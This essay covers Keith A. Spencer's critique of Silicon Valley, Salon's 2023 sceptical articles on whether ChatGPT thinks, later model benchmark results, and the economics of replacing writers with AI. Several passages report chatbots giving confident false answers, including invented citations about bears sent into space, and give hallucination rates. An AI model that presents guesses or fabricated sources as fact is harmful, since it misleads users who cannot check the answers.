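# Keith A. Spencer and Salon on ChatGPT, Machine Intelligence and the Automation of Work

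## Spencer's critique of Silicon Valley before ChatGPT

Keith A. Spencer is an American writer, a critic of the technology industry and a former editor at Salon, a US online magazine of news, politics and culture. His book *A People's History of Silicon Valley* is about the people the industry has used or pushed aside. He writes more about technology companies and how they sell themselves than about how their machines work. The work described here predates ChatGPT, but two of its claims are directly relevant to ChatGPT. Spencer argues that technology firms are ordinary profit-seekers whose talk of "the future" is a sales technique, and that computers cannot do some kinds of thinking, including literary criticism. When ChatGPT appeared, Salon published several sceptical articles about it by other writers.

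OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The model is a neural network, a statistical model made of many connected nodes, and training adjusts the weight of each connection. SRO (2023), a survey research group at the University of Michigan, told its staff that such models are for "understanding and producing language and text", though sceptics dispute the word "understanding". Generative AI is the wider term for systems that produce text, images, sound or computer code. Journalists quickly saw that it was relevant to them. Within weeks of the release, Cory Bergman (2022) predicted in *The AI content flood* that humans would write less and that machine-written text would flood the internet.

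### Spencer's career and byline

Spencer grew up in Arizona, but his family goes back about six generations in California. He studied physics, taught science and mathematics in San Francisco and Menlo Park, and was editor-in-chief of The Bold Italic, a Bay Area culture magazine, before he joined Salon. By January 2019 he was Salon's West Coast cover editor and ran its coverage of technology, science and health. Most of these details come from *From apricots to Apple* (2019), a long, friendly Salon interview by Andrew O'Hehir, the magazine's executive editor, who disclosed at the start that he was Spencer's boss. The interview is the fullest account Spencer has given of the book.

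Salon's author page lists Spencer's subjects as capitalism, science, labor and culture. His articles there include "Against meal kits", "The piecemeal welfare state" and "The Cosmic Crisp apple is not the future", as well as pieces on Facebook and Starbucks.

Spencer's known views on what computers can and cannot do date from before ChatGPT existed. No article on ChatGPT has turned up under his byline, at Salon or elsewhere, and neither has an earlier essay devoted to robots, automation or AI. Salon's listing of articles on artificial intelligence shows other people's bylines on its early 2023 pieces about the chatbot, such as "The ChatGPT grift" by Jeffrey Lee Funk and Gary N. Smith. Spencer may still have written about it. His Salon page carries an item with an illustration from April 2023, so he was probably still contributing then, and his biography there mentions a Substack newsletter.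 He also seems to have an author page at Al Jazeera, but a copy of it lists no articles.

### Whose history the book tells

Eyewear Publishing released Spencer's 228-page book in 2019, with a subtitle that accuses the technology industry of exploiting workers, eroding privacy and undermining democracy. The main title follows Howard Zinn's *A People's History of the United States*, which retold the national story from the side of people without power. Spencer wanted to do the same for Silicon Valley, with the workers who make its products and the people who lost their homes as the industry grew. The publisher's description also includes people "made obsolete" by the industry. That phrase is the closest the description comes to mentioning automation, and Spencer and O'Hehir did not discuss the subject when they talked.

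Spencer told O'Hehir that he had to write a kind of double history because Silicon Valley is both a place and a name for an industry that operates everywhere. The book begins locally, when the Santa Clara Valley was farmland and Spencer's own family had apricot, plum and walnut orchards in the region. Semiconductor makers came next, and the defence industry took an early interest in them because it wanted integrated circuits for nuclear missiles. Computer companies such as Apple followed, then the web boom that collapsed around 2001, then social media. The history extends beyond California as the industry's reach grows.

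Spencer's critique extends beyond California, mainly to the workers in the industry's supply chain. He traces the hardware to Foxconn's factories in China, where workers assemble many Apple products under harsh conditions, and then to the Democratic Republic of Congo, where miners dig the metals used in microchips. He complains that the public sees the founder on stage but never these workers. He also accuses technology companies in general of finding ever more inventive ways to underpay people, often while persuading them that the arrangement is good for them.

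Spencer's example of displacement was his own grandfather, who was born in Mountain View and lived in the Bay Area all his life apart from service in the Second World War. At 90 he was evicted from his home in Menlo Park. He and his partner tried moving to Chico, a cheaper, unfamiliar town in the Central Valley where he knew nobody, and his dementia got worse. Spencer said venture capitalists moved into the house. People in the industry like to speak of a "tech community", but Spencer argued that no community came forward to keep his grandfather in the only place he knew. The story explains the tone of the book, though one case can't show how many other people were displaced, or how much of his decline at that age was due to the move.

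Spencer also described the part users played, recalling a speaker at a 2005 Stanford conference who warned of a "participatory panopticon". A panopticon is a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, but in the speaker's version people would volunteer for it. Spencer thinks this came true with "surveillance capitalism", the business of making money from the details of people's lives. In his view, companies first had to create the habit of sharing those details. Ten years earlier, he said, he would have found it strange for anyone to share a picture of their breakfast. But companies can earn more from people who spend more time looking at a screen, so they had a strong incentive to make such sharing feel normal.

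O'Hehir asked whether technology firms had caused the fragmentation of American society or profited from it. Spencer answered that they had created a lot of inequality and wrecked many middle-class communities, but that, given the economic trends, the world was going to become far more unequal anyway. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because if inequality was coming regardless, much of what the book describes is a history of capitalism in one valley, and the technology matters less than the title implies.

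### Selling the future

Spencer would probably accept that, because his central claim about the industry is that it isn't special. He told O'Hehir that technology firms are not fundamentally different from carmakers and snack food makers, which exist to make money and will do what it takes. Technology firms stand apart because of their image.

Spencer traced Silicon Valley's image partly to a Western habit of treating technology and progress as the same thing. An industry with "tech" in its name automatically gets credit for progress, even when a particular company's work is neutral or harmful. He thought the end of the Cold War also helped, by convincing many people that no alternative to the existing political order was possible. Young people who wanted to change the world had little hope of doing it through politics, so they turned to the hope offered in the language of business and technology.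 Spencer said he had met many people in the industry who studied business and technology for this reason, which he found odd, since he would study politics or art. He called Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, a brilliant marketer who turned himself into a brand that included his turtleneck.

This works well as an argument about trust. If the public trusts a software company more than a maker of crisps only because it vaguely associates the company with progress, the public is making a mistake. Spencer is less helpful on cases where the public has better reasons for that trust.

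### "STEM supremacy"

In three essays from 2018 and 2019, Spencer traced this unearned trust to the belief that people who know science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) are wiser in general than people who know history or literature. He called this belief "STEM supremacy". He had met it as a physics student, among classmates who thought that understanding physics meant understanding the whole world. He told O'Hehir that scientists feel free to comment on world affairs, while few historians comment on particle physics.

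The earliest of the three, *The cryptocurrency bubble stems from our STEM obsession* (2018), describes "ArtCoin", a hypothetical digital currency that people earn by answering questions about art history, such as who designed Park Güell. Most readers will find the idea silly. Yet Spencer argues that Bitcoin also rewards one narrow kind of knowledge, the computational kind, and people call it the future of money. In 2014 he had tried to mine Dogecoin, another such currency, on his home computer, and gave up despite having a science degree and some programming experience. He concludes that cryptocurrency valuations were "ethereal, cultural", and that the excitement reflected a story about who holds power in America, now that the rich were people who had learned to code.

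The comparison is clever but doesn't quite hold. Spencer himself points out that mining had come to need fast hardware and a good deal of electricity, and that speculators with no computing knowledge were getting rich too. That looks more like a system that rewards capital than one that rewards expertise. The essay's account of hype, in which a price can rest on what buyers believe about the sellers, holds up better. Spencer also limits his criticism, writing that it matters that mining favours the technically skilled only if one believes the boosters who present Bitcoin as a utopian device.

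In *Tech's dark overlords* (2019), an essay for the British site UnHerd, Spencer extended his argument to politics. He begins with film superheroes, noting that Iron Man is an engineer, Batman a technologist and the Hulk a physicist. He then argues that organisations propose solutions to social problems they know little about and get a hearing because the solutions sound scientific. He also discusses people who would hand government to technologists, such as Justine Tunney, a Google engineer who called for "open-source authoritarianism"; Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who argued for autocracy under the name Mencius Moldbug; and Peter Thiel, the investor who backed Yarvin's company and wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy compatible. Spencer also regards contempt for the democratic state as part of cryptocurrency's design.

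These examples show that such opinions existed in Silicon Valley and that at least one very rich man sympathized with some of them, but not that the opinions were common, and Spencer gives no figures. He does better on the link between business and politics in *Revenge of the nerd-kings*, which Salon published in April 2019. It quotes a 2012 lecture in which Thiel said that a startup "is basically structured as a monarchy". If founders spend their working lives in charge of something like a small kingdom, and the press treats them as visionaries, it's easier to see why a few of them might want to run a country that way.

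In the same essay, Spencer makes his most direct statements about what computers can do. He draws on Jean-François Lyotard, a French philosopher who predicted in the late 1970s that societies would abandon any knowledge they could not translate into quantities of information. Lyotard separated "positivist" knowledge, which is useful to technology, from "hermeneutic" knowledge, the interpretation of texts and meanings practised in the humanities. Spencer reasons that because computers handle positivist knowledge, a society that runs on them comes to value it and to mock hermeneutic knowledge, as in the jokes about humanities graduates working at McDonald's. He also suspects that the technology industry's grants for "digital humanities", which often means applying statistics to literature, help to head off criticism.

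Spencer's argument depends on a firm distinction between what computers can and can't process. He wrote that the idea of a computer producing a literary analysis of a Kurt Vonnegut story "sounds absurd because it is", since computers do not process data that way and technology companies do not design them for it. At the end of the essay, he called critical thinking impossible for computers.

The first of these claims held for less than four years. An essayist in The Millions who was not enthusiastic about the technology granted that ChatGPT produced "writing at about the level of a B- freshman composition paper", and the example was a student essay on gender in Edgar Allan Poe's "The Fall of the House of Usher". That is literary analysis, though not very good, and later models write it much better. The second claim is harder to settle, because someone can always reply that the program produces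 the essay without thinking, as several Salon contributors later did. But in 2019 Spencer treated the inability to think critically and the inability to write the essay as one fact, and programs can now write the essay whether or not they can think critically.

This also complicates the argument Spencer took from Lyotard, that interpretation would lose its standing because machines could not do it. If machines can produce passable interpretation at almost no cost, it may instead lose standing because it is cheap, and Spencer's worry about the humanities could turn out to be right for nearly the opposite reason.

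### Can a profit-seeker make something valuable?

Spencer's own comparison leaves his view of the industry open to an obvious objection. We can learn little about a product's worth from its maker's desire for profit. Carmakers, for example, want profit, and cars are still useful.

O'Hehir came close to making this objection. He cited Johannes Gutenberg's printing press, which also had commercial motives behind it and changed how information travels, though he added that publishers never built such a mythology around themselves. Spencer agreed that publishing had lacked the "PR apparatus". He then said that the industry had no real historical parallel, because it had become a printing press, telephone, telegraph, mapping system, encyclopedia, television and radio all at once. This is a weak reply to the objection, because people have good reason to want the things he listed.

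He has better answers elsewhere. In the UnHerd essay he denies that he is rejecting technology or science, and compares himself to a feminist who opposes patriarchy but not men. He asks that other fields get equal weight and that nobody trust technology executives with the levers of democracy. Someone could agree with all of this and still think the products are excellent. He also argued to O'Hehir that the profit motive shapes the product, and that you can infer a lot about what a phone's makers want you to do with it from the camera on the front. So a device can be useful to its owner and also serve someone else's interests. The people it harms, in Congo or in Menlo Park, are often not the people who enjoy it.

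Spencer doesn't weigh the two sides in the interview or the essays. He never asks how much the maps and the encyclopedia are worth to the billions who use them, or whether a different kind of economy would have produced them. Left-wing histories of the Valley tend to draw this complaint. When Malcolm Harris published *Palo Alto*, a Marxist account of the region, the New York Times reviewer Gary Kamiya objected that Harris made capitalism the root of every evil. 48 Hills' *The ugly side of Silicon Valley* (2023) defended Harris on the ground that Kamiya was deriding the book for being what it was. Spencer is open to a milder version of Kamiya's charge. His account of motive is a sound reason to discount what a company claims for its product, but only testing can show whether the product works.

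## Salon's case in 2022 and 2023 that ChatGPT does not think

Spencer wrote in 2019 that critical thinking was impossible for computers, but he offered no test of the claim. Gary N. Smith offered one in a series of Salon articles that began a month after ChatGPT's release. Smith is an economist and statistician at Pomona College, and his 2018 book *The AI Delusion* had already attacked inflated claims for computers. He wrote some of the articles alone and others with Jeffrey Lee Funk, his co-author on an earlier Salon piece doubting that AI would change the drug industry.

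Salon's topic page on artificial intelligence lists most of the series under short headlines. "Meet the AI that thinks it can write" came out on 1 January 2023. "AI chatbots can write, but can't think" and "Chatbots are having a Tulipmania moment" followed within weeks, then "Don't believe the hype" on 19 March and "ChatGPT is still 'fake' intelligence" on 30 April. The page also lists articles that take different views, including Jonathan May's "ChatGPT is great — you're using it wrong" and Émile P. Torres's "Will a super AI kill us all? Maybe".

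### From patterns to distrust

Smith set out the core of the case in Salon's *An AI that can "write" is feeding delusions*, published on New Year's Day 2023. He was writing about GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. A language model learns which words tend to go together, so it gives "down" a high probability after "fell". Smith says the model can calculate this from statistics without knowing what either word means. A program that doesn't know what its words mean can't compare them with the world, so it can't tell whether its sentences are true. He concludes that nobody should trust such programs with important decisions, including those about loans, medical care or prison sentences.

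Smith also thinks that people astonished by GPT-3 are reacting as users did to Eliza, though GPT-3 is a better trick. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist by repeating a patient's words and asking follow-up questions. Many users told it their secrets even though they knew it was a program.

Smith asked GPT-3 how many pennies would be in each group if he had 47, threw away 44 and divided the rest into three groups. The correct answer is one, but GPT-3's answer was three. When he asked if it was sure, its reply was that 44 divided by 3 is 14.4, which is false and irrelevant. He also asked whether various correlations were meaningful or coincidental. Its answer was "meaningful" for the link between how much someone waters forks and how fast the forks grow. Smith admits that he cherry-picked the correlations, so they show that GPT-3 could fail absurdly but not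 how often it did.

The forks relate to Smith's work on data mining. He argues that as the amount of data grows, the chance that any pattern a computer finds in it is meaningful approaches zero. His evidence is MIND, an investment fund launched in 2017 on the promise that neural networks would make its decisions. By the spring of 2022 its investors had lost 10 percent, while an S&P 500 index fund had gained 63 percent. But one failed fund is weak evidence about what a program can learn from text. Share prices are mostly noise to anyone trying to forecast them, whereas a pattern that appears in millions of sentences often reflects something real, such as a rule of grammar or arithmetic.

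In their Salon article "Don't believe the hype", Funk and Smith reported asking ChatGPT how many bears the Russians had sent into space. The correct answer is none, but ChatGPT answered five, named each one, and generated three fake references attributed to The Atlantic, National Geographic and NASA. Two of the names come from the Soviet space programme, though Zvezdochka was a dog and Ivan Ivanovich a mannequin. This fits Smith's picture of a machine that recombines related text. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Funk and Smith were more worried about errors that sound believable. They cite a report that ChatGPT had given plausible answers to tax questions on a support forum, all of which tax experts found to be wrong.

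The linguist Noam Chomsky took a similar view. Fortune (2023) reported on a New York Times essay he wrote with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull in March 2023. The three called the chatbots "marvels of machine learning", but Chomsky doubted that the technology would ever be capable of the original discussion that human brains excel at.

### Three cards in a box

Smith's most careful test is in Salon's *ChatGPT and its ilk are still "fake" intelligence* (2023), the April article. A box holds one card that is red on both sides, one that is blue on both sides, and one that is red on one side and green on the other. You draw a card at random, look at a random side and see red. How likely is it that the other side is green?

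The answer is one third. The cards have three red sides in total, you are equally likely to be looking at any of them, and only one has green on the back. One half is a tempting wrong answer because ruling out the blue card leaves two cards.

ChatGPT said zero. It began sensibly by ruling out the blue card, and it chose a suitable tool, Bayes' theorem, which for this puzzle reads:

P(green back | red front) = P(red front | green back) × P(green back) ÷ P(red front)

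The correct values on the right are 1, 1/6 and 1/2, which give 1/3. ChatGPT got the 1/2, but only because its mix-up of the figures for the two remaining cards cancelled out. It put the chance of a green back at 1/3, which is the chance of drawing the red-and-green card, but that card has its green side on the back only half the time. The chance of a red front, given a green back, is 1, because only one card has any green on it and its other side is red. ChatGPT put this chance at 0, which made its final answer 0 as well.

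ChatGPT added that seeing red gives no information about the other side, because the card could equally be either of the two. This explanation contradicts both ChatGPT's answer and itself. If seeing red gave no information, the probability of the red-and-green card would still be 1/3, but if the two cards were equally likely, it would be 1/2.

Smith concludes that ChatGPT had strung together the kind of text that usually surrounds such problems. This is pretty convincing for ChatGPT in April 2023, because the answer has all the parts of a textbook solution in the right order, but some of the contents are nonsense. Anyone who could picture the cards would have seen that zero was impossible.

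The test is much weaker support for a general claim about language models. Students who have half-learned Bayes' theorem give similarly muddled answers, and their teachers don't conclude that they will never understand it. Smith also says that puzzles like this one are surely in the chatbots' training data, so if ChatGPT had answered one third, he could have attributed the answer to memory rather than counting it as evidence of understanding.

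In the same article, Smith does set one requirement for real artificial intelligence, which is that a model must pass Winograd schema challenges. These ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. He gave ChatGPT a sentence in which a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it is too small", and asked what "it" was. People see at once that it is the suitcase. ChatGPT chose the trophy, and so did Google's chatbot Bard, even though Bard identified the sentence as a Winograd schema. Smith doesn't say what passing would prove.

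### Feeling and competence

That article's subheading denies that chatbots can have "real" sentience, and Smith describes Alan Turing's test as a way to find out whether a computer is sentient. Sentience usually means the capacity to have experiences, such as pain. But Turing's test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and Smith's own tests measure whether it gets answers right. A pocket calculator can do the sum with the pennies, and nobody supposes that it feels anything. Smith could therefore be right that ChatGPT isn't sentient, but this would tell us very little about whether it can do someone's taxes.

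Salon took up sentience more directly in *ChatGPT isn't sentient. Could we build a chatbot that is?*, an interview with Chirag Shah, a data science professor at the University of Washington. It came soon after OpenAI released its more capable model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The background to the interview was the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had claimed the previous summer that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The interviewer had half believed Lemoine's transcripts, but no longer did after using ChatGPT.

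When asked how anyone could prove that a machine was sentient, Shah mostly talked about intelligence. He distinguished narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks such as chess, from general AI, which would have broad intelligence, and from superintelligence, which would go beyond that. He thought ChatGPT was still closer to narrow AI and that talk of general intelligence was hype. People had only ever conversed in natural language with other people, so they took its fluency as a sign of a mind. They also extended to it a trust that evolved between humans, and Shah noted that scammers exploit the same instinct.

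Shah's view so far is close to Smith's, but he was much less sure that the line between real and fake intelligence matters. He thought the Turing test was no longer useful because many systems could pass it easily. He suggested that even if these systems only pretend to be intelligent, pretending well enough might itself be a measure of intelligence, or the label might not matter because people care about the result. He worried more about people using chatbots for things their makers had not designed them for, such as medical diagnosis, and he wanted AI products to be tested before release, as drugs and even toothpaste are.

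### What the models went on to do

Smith's articles claim that language models don't understand words, and predict that they therefore can't reason logically and that training them on more text won't help. He wrote in January 2023 that larger models might produce more convincing "BS", but that it would still be BS as long as they lacked understanding. By April he was calling them "inexorably hobbled". His prediction can be checked against what the models do, though someone could still maintain that they don't understand words however well they perform.

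Others, including the blogger Kevin Drum, predicted the opposite. Drum wrote on Jabberwocking that ChatGPT already produced high-school-level text on almost any subject, and would likely reach college level and then PhD level in a few more years. His low opinion of the human mind made this easier for him to believe. He thought that if crude text prediction could produce such human-looking essays, people should ask what that implied about their own brains.

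In March, Funk and Smith mainly criticized Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" had forecast that programs "that can think" would be reading legal documents and advising people on their health within five years. Funk and Smith treated this as the latest in a long line of premature predictions from Silicon Valley and noted, much as Spencer would have, that Altman had something to sell. But Altman had also called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and said that relying on it for anything important was a mistake, remarks Smith had quoted in January.

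Altman's five years ran out in 2026, and programs do read legal documents and give medical advice. Halpern (2023), in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, described models summarising legal documents and making a start on diagnosis well before the deadline, though she didn't think they understood what they were doing. Altman hadn't said how good the advice would be, so his prediction was fairly easy to meet, and people still dispute whether these programs "can think". But he was right about the tasks, which anyone can check. He was too cautious about new scientific discoveries. He expected programs to do assembly-line work within a decade and to make discoveries in the decades after that.

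They have already come in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) published the proof with "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result is strong evidence against Smith's prediction, because the models could not have copied a proof that didn't exist in their training data, and "BS" would not pass a proof checker however convincing it sounded.

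Broader tests support the same conclusion. In "Humanity's Last Exam", Phan and colleagues (January 2025) introduced a test of hard questions from many academic disciplines, on which the best model scored 8% on the full set. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, Anthropic (November 2026) reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". Exams reward knowledge as well as reasoning, so the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 may be better evidence. In "ARC-AGI-3", the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) reported that people could solve all of the test's environments and that leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but the standard figure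 is better for comparison.

Smith's best defence is probably that these systems are not simply GPT-3 with more text. He complained in 2023 that language models did not use calculators, and now they can. Developers also train them on problems with checkable answers and let them work at length before replying. Perhaps he was right that more text alone would not have been enough. Still, developers got past whatever was holding GPT-3 back by adding to a language model, without first having to give it a separate faculty of understanding.

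The argument is weak where it infers what a model has learned from how it learns. Saying that a model only predicts words describes its task but leaves open how it does the task. *Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants some truth to calling the models pattern matchers or autocomplete engines, but objects that these labels bring in further conclusions, such as that the models only memorise. It points to evidence that they can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world similar to our own. Smith's pennies show how this could happen. Suppose a developer trains a program to predict the next word in many sums of that kind. The program can do a little better by learning that small numbers often come next, and far better by learning to subtract and divide.

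None of this proves that the models understand anything, and Smith hasn't changed his position. Mind Matters' *Gary Smith* page lists his article "No, Large Reasoning Models Do Not Reason". He can hold this position consistently, but it has become less useful. Readers in 2023 had a reason to care whether ChatGPT understood, because Smith told them that a machine without understanding would fail at anything that needed logic. If such a machine can prove a theorem that had been open for 35 years, readers can no longer use its lack of understanding to predict when it will fail.

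Writing later in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell acknowledges in *Jagged Intelligence* that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, but she is wary of the story that "true artificial intelligence has finally arrived". Rapaport (2026) allows that language models may not be intelligent, but argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people believe the models have it. On this view, the social and moral trouble comes from people taking the models' output at face value, whether or not the models pass a Turing test.

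### How often they guess

Smith's warning about confident falsehoods has held up better than his prediction about reasoning. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calculates what it calls a hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), the firm gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum effort. Its "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) listed rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

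Of the questions that Astra did not answer correctly, it guessed on 59% instead of admitting that it didn't know. This does not mean that most of its answers are false, because the rate leaves out every question it answered correctly. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60%, and it has given 6 false answers. A model that gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 60 has a rate of 20%, but it has given twice as many false answers.

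Argon's 4% is some evidence against Smith's claim that language models had no way of assessing whether their own statements were true, because Argon declined to answer nearly all the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A model could also achieve this by refusing almost everything, so the rate means little without the number of correct answers. But unless Argon is refusing many questions it could answer correctly, it has some usable signal of which ones it can't.

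Astra, the model with the remarkable ARC-AGI-3 scores, still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't get right. Smith traced bad reasoning and confident falsehood to the same cause, a lack of understanding, which suggests that the two should improve together or not at all. But reasoning has improved enormously, while leading models vary widely in how often they guess.

That leaves most users roughly in the position Smith described. A computer can check a mathematician's proof if it is written in Lean, but someone who asks about their taxes gets a fluent answer, usually has no expert at hand to check it, and may never learn that it was a guess.

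## Writers, journalists and the motives for automation, 2023 to 2026

Writers had reason to worry about ChatGPT even if Smith was right about its limits. Unlike someone who asks it about taxes and wants the right answer, a publisher that wants profitable articles can perhaps accept a few inaccurate ones. Spencer's point that technology firms are ordinary profit-seekers also applies to publishers. At Salon, Alison Stine wrote about AI-written story pitches, an early sign of trouble for editors.

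### A flood of bad stories

Clarkesworld, a US science fiction magazine, stopped accepting submissions in February 2023. Before October 2022 its editor, Neil Clarke, had banned fewer than 25 people a month for submitting plagiarised or machine-written stories. Fast Company Middle East (2023) reported that he banned 50 in December, just under 120 in January, and more than 500 in February before the month was over.

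The chatbot-written stories were bad. Clarke told Fortune (2023) that their senders had "absolutely no hope" of selling them to the magazine. But sending one takes almost no effort, so even a tiny chance of a sale can make it seem worthwhile, and the magazine's staff have to spend time reading it. Clarke thought the tools for detecting AI text were too unreliable to help. The chatbots harmed writers in this case without producing anything publishable, because beginners who wrote their own stories lost a place to send them.

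Some later fakes were more convincing. The Mill, a Manchester news outlet, reported that a supposed freelancer named Margaux Blanchard pitched the editor Jacob Furedi an article about Gravemont, a decommissioned mining town in Colorado. Furedi liked the idea until he found that the town didn't exist. Wired and Business Insider had already published Blanchard, and The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, names both among the outlets that have published AI-generated content and then retracted it. The Tyee had also received a run of suspicious pitches. It worries that editors, some of whom have a duty to encourage new and underrepresented writers, will become warier of assigning them work.

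### CNET, BuzzFeed and the reader

Clarke and Furedi were trying to keep machine-written text out, but other publishers wanted it. Mathew Ingram described the first experiments in CJR's *Is AI software a partner for journalism, or a disaster?* (2023). At about the time of ChatGPT's release, the technology news site CNET quietly began publishing articles written with the help of AI. A note on the site said human editors had checked them all. Futurism, another technology site, then reported that many contained errors and some were plagiarised. CNET's owner, Red Ventures, told staff it was pausing its use of the software, which it said it had developed itself.

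The failure of the human check matters more than the individual errors. Checking fluent text is slow, and paying an editor to do it properly uses up much of the money the software saved. Funk and Smith predicted in Salon that March that "the truth checking will often be cursory", and CNET was already an example.

BuzzFeed's share price more than doubled after it announced that it would use OpenAI's software to make quizzes and personalise content. Two Bloomberg journalists compared the rise to the cryptocurrency craze, when announcing a partnership in the field could make a company's shares surge. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, told staff that the plan was not about "workplace reduction", and the company was reportedly keeping its newsroom focused on journalism by people.

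The Associated Press had used automation for company earnings reports since 2015, because these often follow a formula. Jack Shafer, a media columnist at Politico, wrote that journalism "doesn't exist to give reporters and editors a paycheck". He argued that it exists to serve readers, so newsrooms should welcome AI if it helps them do that. Max Read, a former editor at Gawker, thought that any story about using AI was fundamentally a story about labor automation, whether the tools replaced journalists or made each of them produce more.

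Shafer is right that a lost job doesn't prove readers are worse off, but he doesn't address the case in which the owner gains while the writer and readers both lose.

### Worse and more profitable

Here is such a case, with invented figures. An article by a human writer costs $200 and earns $300 in advertising, for a profit of $100. A poorer, machine-made article costs $40 and earns only $180, for a profit of $140. The publisher makes $40 more from the worse article. Replacing the writer pays whenever

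saving in cost > loss of revenue

and here the saving is $160 and the loss is $120. By Shafer's own standard this is a bad swap. The drop in revenue is a rough sign that readers value the article less, and because they were reading it free, none of the saving reaches them.

Some clients reason this way. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes an anonymous copywriter whose biggest client had just switched to ChatGPT. The client, a marketer, admitted that the AI's work wasn't nearly as good but said he "can't ignore the profit margin". The copywriter had signed up to deliver food for DoorDash.

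According to TechSpot, a writer using the pseudonym Benjamin Miller told the BBC that he had led more than 60 writers and editors who produced articles promoting a company that packages and resells data. In early 2023 his employer began using AI to cut costs. At first a model turned headlines into outlines, and the team wrote the articles. Months later management had the model write whole articles, and most of the team lost their jobs. Futurism's *Writing Wrongs* reports that Miller was soon the only person left on the team and spent his time making the machine's prose sound more human.

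Hollywood screenwriters could resist together through their union, the Writers Guild of America. According to USC Annenberg, the union went on strike on 2 May 2023 over streaming payments and the growing use of AI. A freelance copywriter with one big client has far less bargaining power.

Lawsuits and cancelled advertising can make automation the less profitable choice. If one machine-made article in 50 leads to a $2,500 loss, the average cost is $50 an article. The profit falls to $90, and the human writer is again more profitable. A publisher can easily miss this, because the losses come later than the savings. Readers who stop trusting the site may also stop reading its good articles, and that loss won't appear in the accounts for the bad articles.

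Search engines can change the result too. Dave Karpf, who studies internet politics at George Washington University, was reminded of the "content farms" of 2009 and 2010, which paid writers tiny sums for articles based on popular searches. These sites seemed likely to ruin journalism until Google moved low-quality pages down its rankings. In the example, automation stops being more profitable once the machine-made article earns less than $140. But by February 2023 Google was preparing its own chatbot, and Ingram pointed out that search engines might soon answer questions without linking to anyone, which would hurt good and bad articles alike. If revenue from both halved, the human article would lose $50 and the machine-made one would still make $50, so publishers have the strongest reason to automate when they are already in trouble.

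The publisher could also have a writer work with AI. If together they could produce the $300 article for $120, the profit would be $180, more than from either alone. Readers would lose nothing, though the publisher might need fewer writers.

The machine doesn't always write worse than people, though all of this assumes it does. In the Daily Herald, the novelist Keith Raffel described a study in which expert writers from American universities and ChatGPT imitated 50 major authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, giving it extra training for the task, both expert and lay readers preferred its writing. The researchers estimated that it could generate a 100,000-word novel for $81. Raffel, who had spent at least a year on each of his five novels, calculated that he would earn about 4 cents an hour if he matched that price. Imitating a famous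 style is a narrow skill that doesn't include finding anything out, but writers whose main advantage is good prose can't count on keeping that advantage.

### An experiment on business writing

In their March 2023 article, Funk and Smith discussed stronger evidence about people who work with ChatGPT. Two economics graduate students at MIT had given 444 experienced, college-educated professionals 20- to 30-minute writing tasks, such as press releases, short reports and emails. On average, ChatGPT reduced the time spent by 0.8 standard deviations and raised quality by 0.4. If the results followed bell curves with equal spreads, the average person with ChatGPT was faster than about 79% of people without it and did better work than about 66% of them.

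The students, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, published the final version of their study, which had 453 participants, in Science that July. They found a 40% saving in time and an 18% gain in quality. If that time saving carried over to a whole job, six people could do the work of ten.

Funk and Smith praised the experiment's design but doubted that its results would apply to everyday work. They thought the tasks were low-level boilerplate and the detailed instructions supplied much of what was needed, leaving ChatGPT to do what it does best, "generate generic BS". They also pointed to a survey two weeks later, in which two-thirds of the participants were not using ChatGPT in their daily work. Most of these said it lacked knowledge specific to their jobs, such as facts about their customers or their company's products. The researchers had acknowledged this limitation.

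The objection about context is good, though a company can partly meet it by giving the program its own documents. The survey is less damaging than Funk and Smith suggest, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and a third of the participants were already using it at work. Many people also earn a living by writing boilerplate. Miller's team produced promotional articles for a data company, so a program that could do only that kind of writing could still do their work.

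Funk and Smith also warned that an average can hide disasters, as it did for the statistician who drowned in a river with an average depth of two feet. The warning matters for legal or financial documents, where one false sentence can do more harm than many hours of saved time can offset. It matters much less for an article that few people will read closely.

### Fewer hires

By late 2026 there was better evidence of what AI could do on paid projects. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that gives real freelance projects to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The score is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. Anthropic (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while two other leading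 models scored about 21%.

A client still has to work out which results are good, and may pay someone to do it, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can take 41.3% of freelance work. But the test's standard is stricter than many clients' own. The copywriter's client accepted work that he knew was worse, which this test would have counted as a failure.

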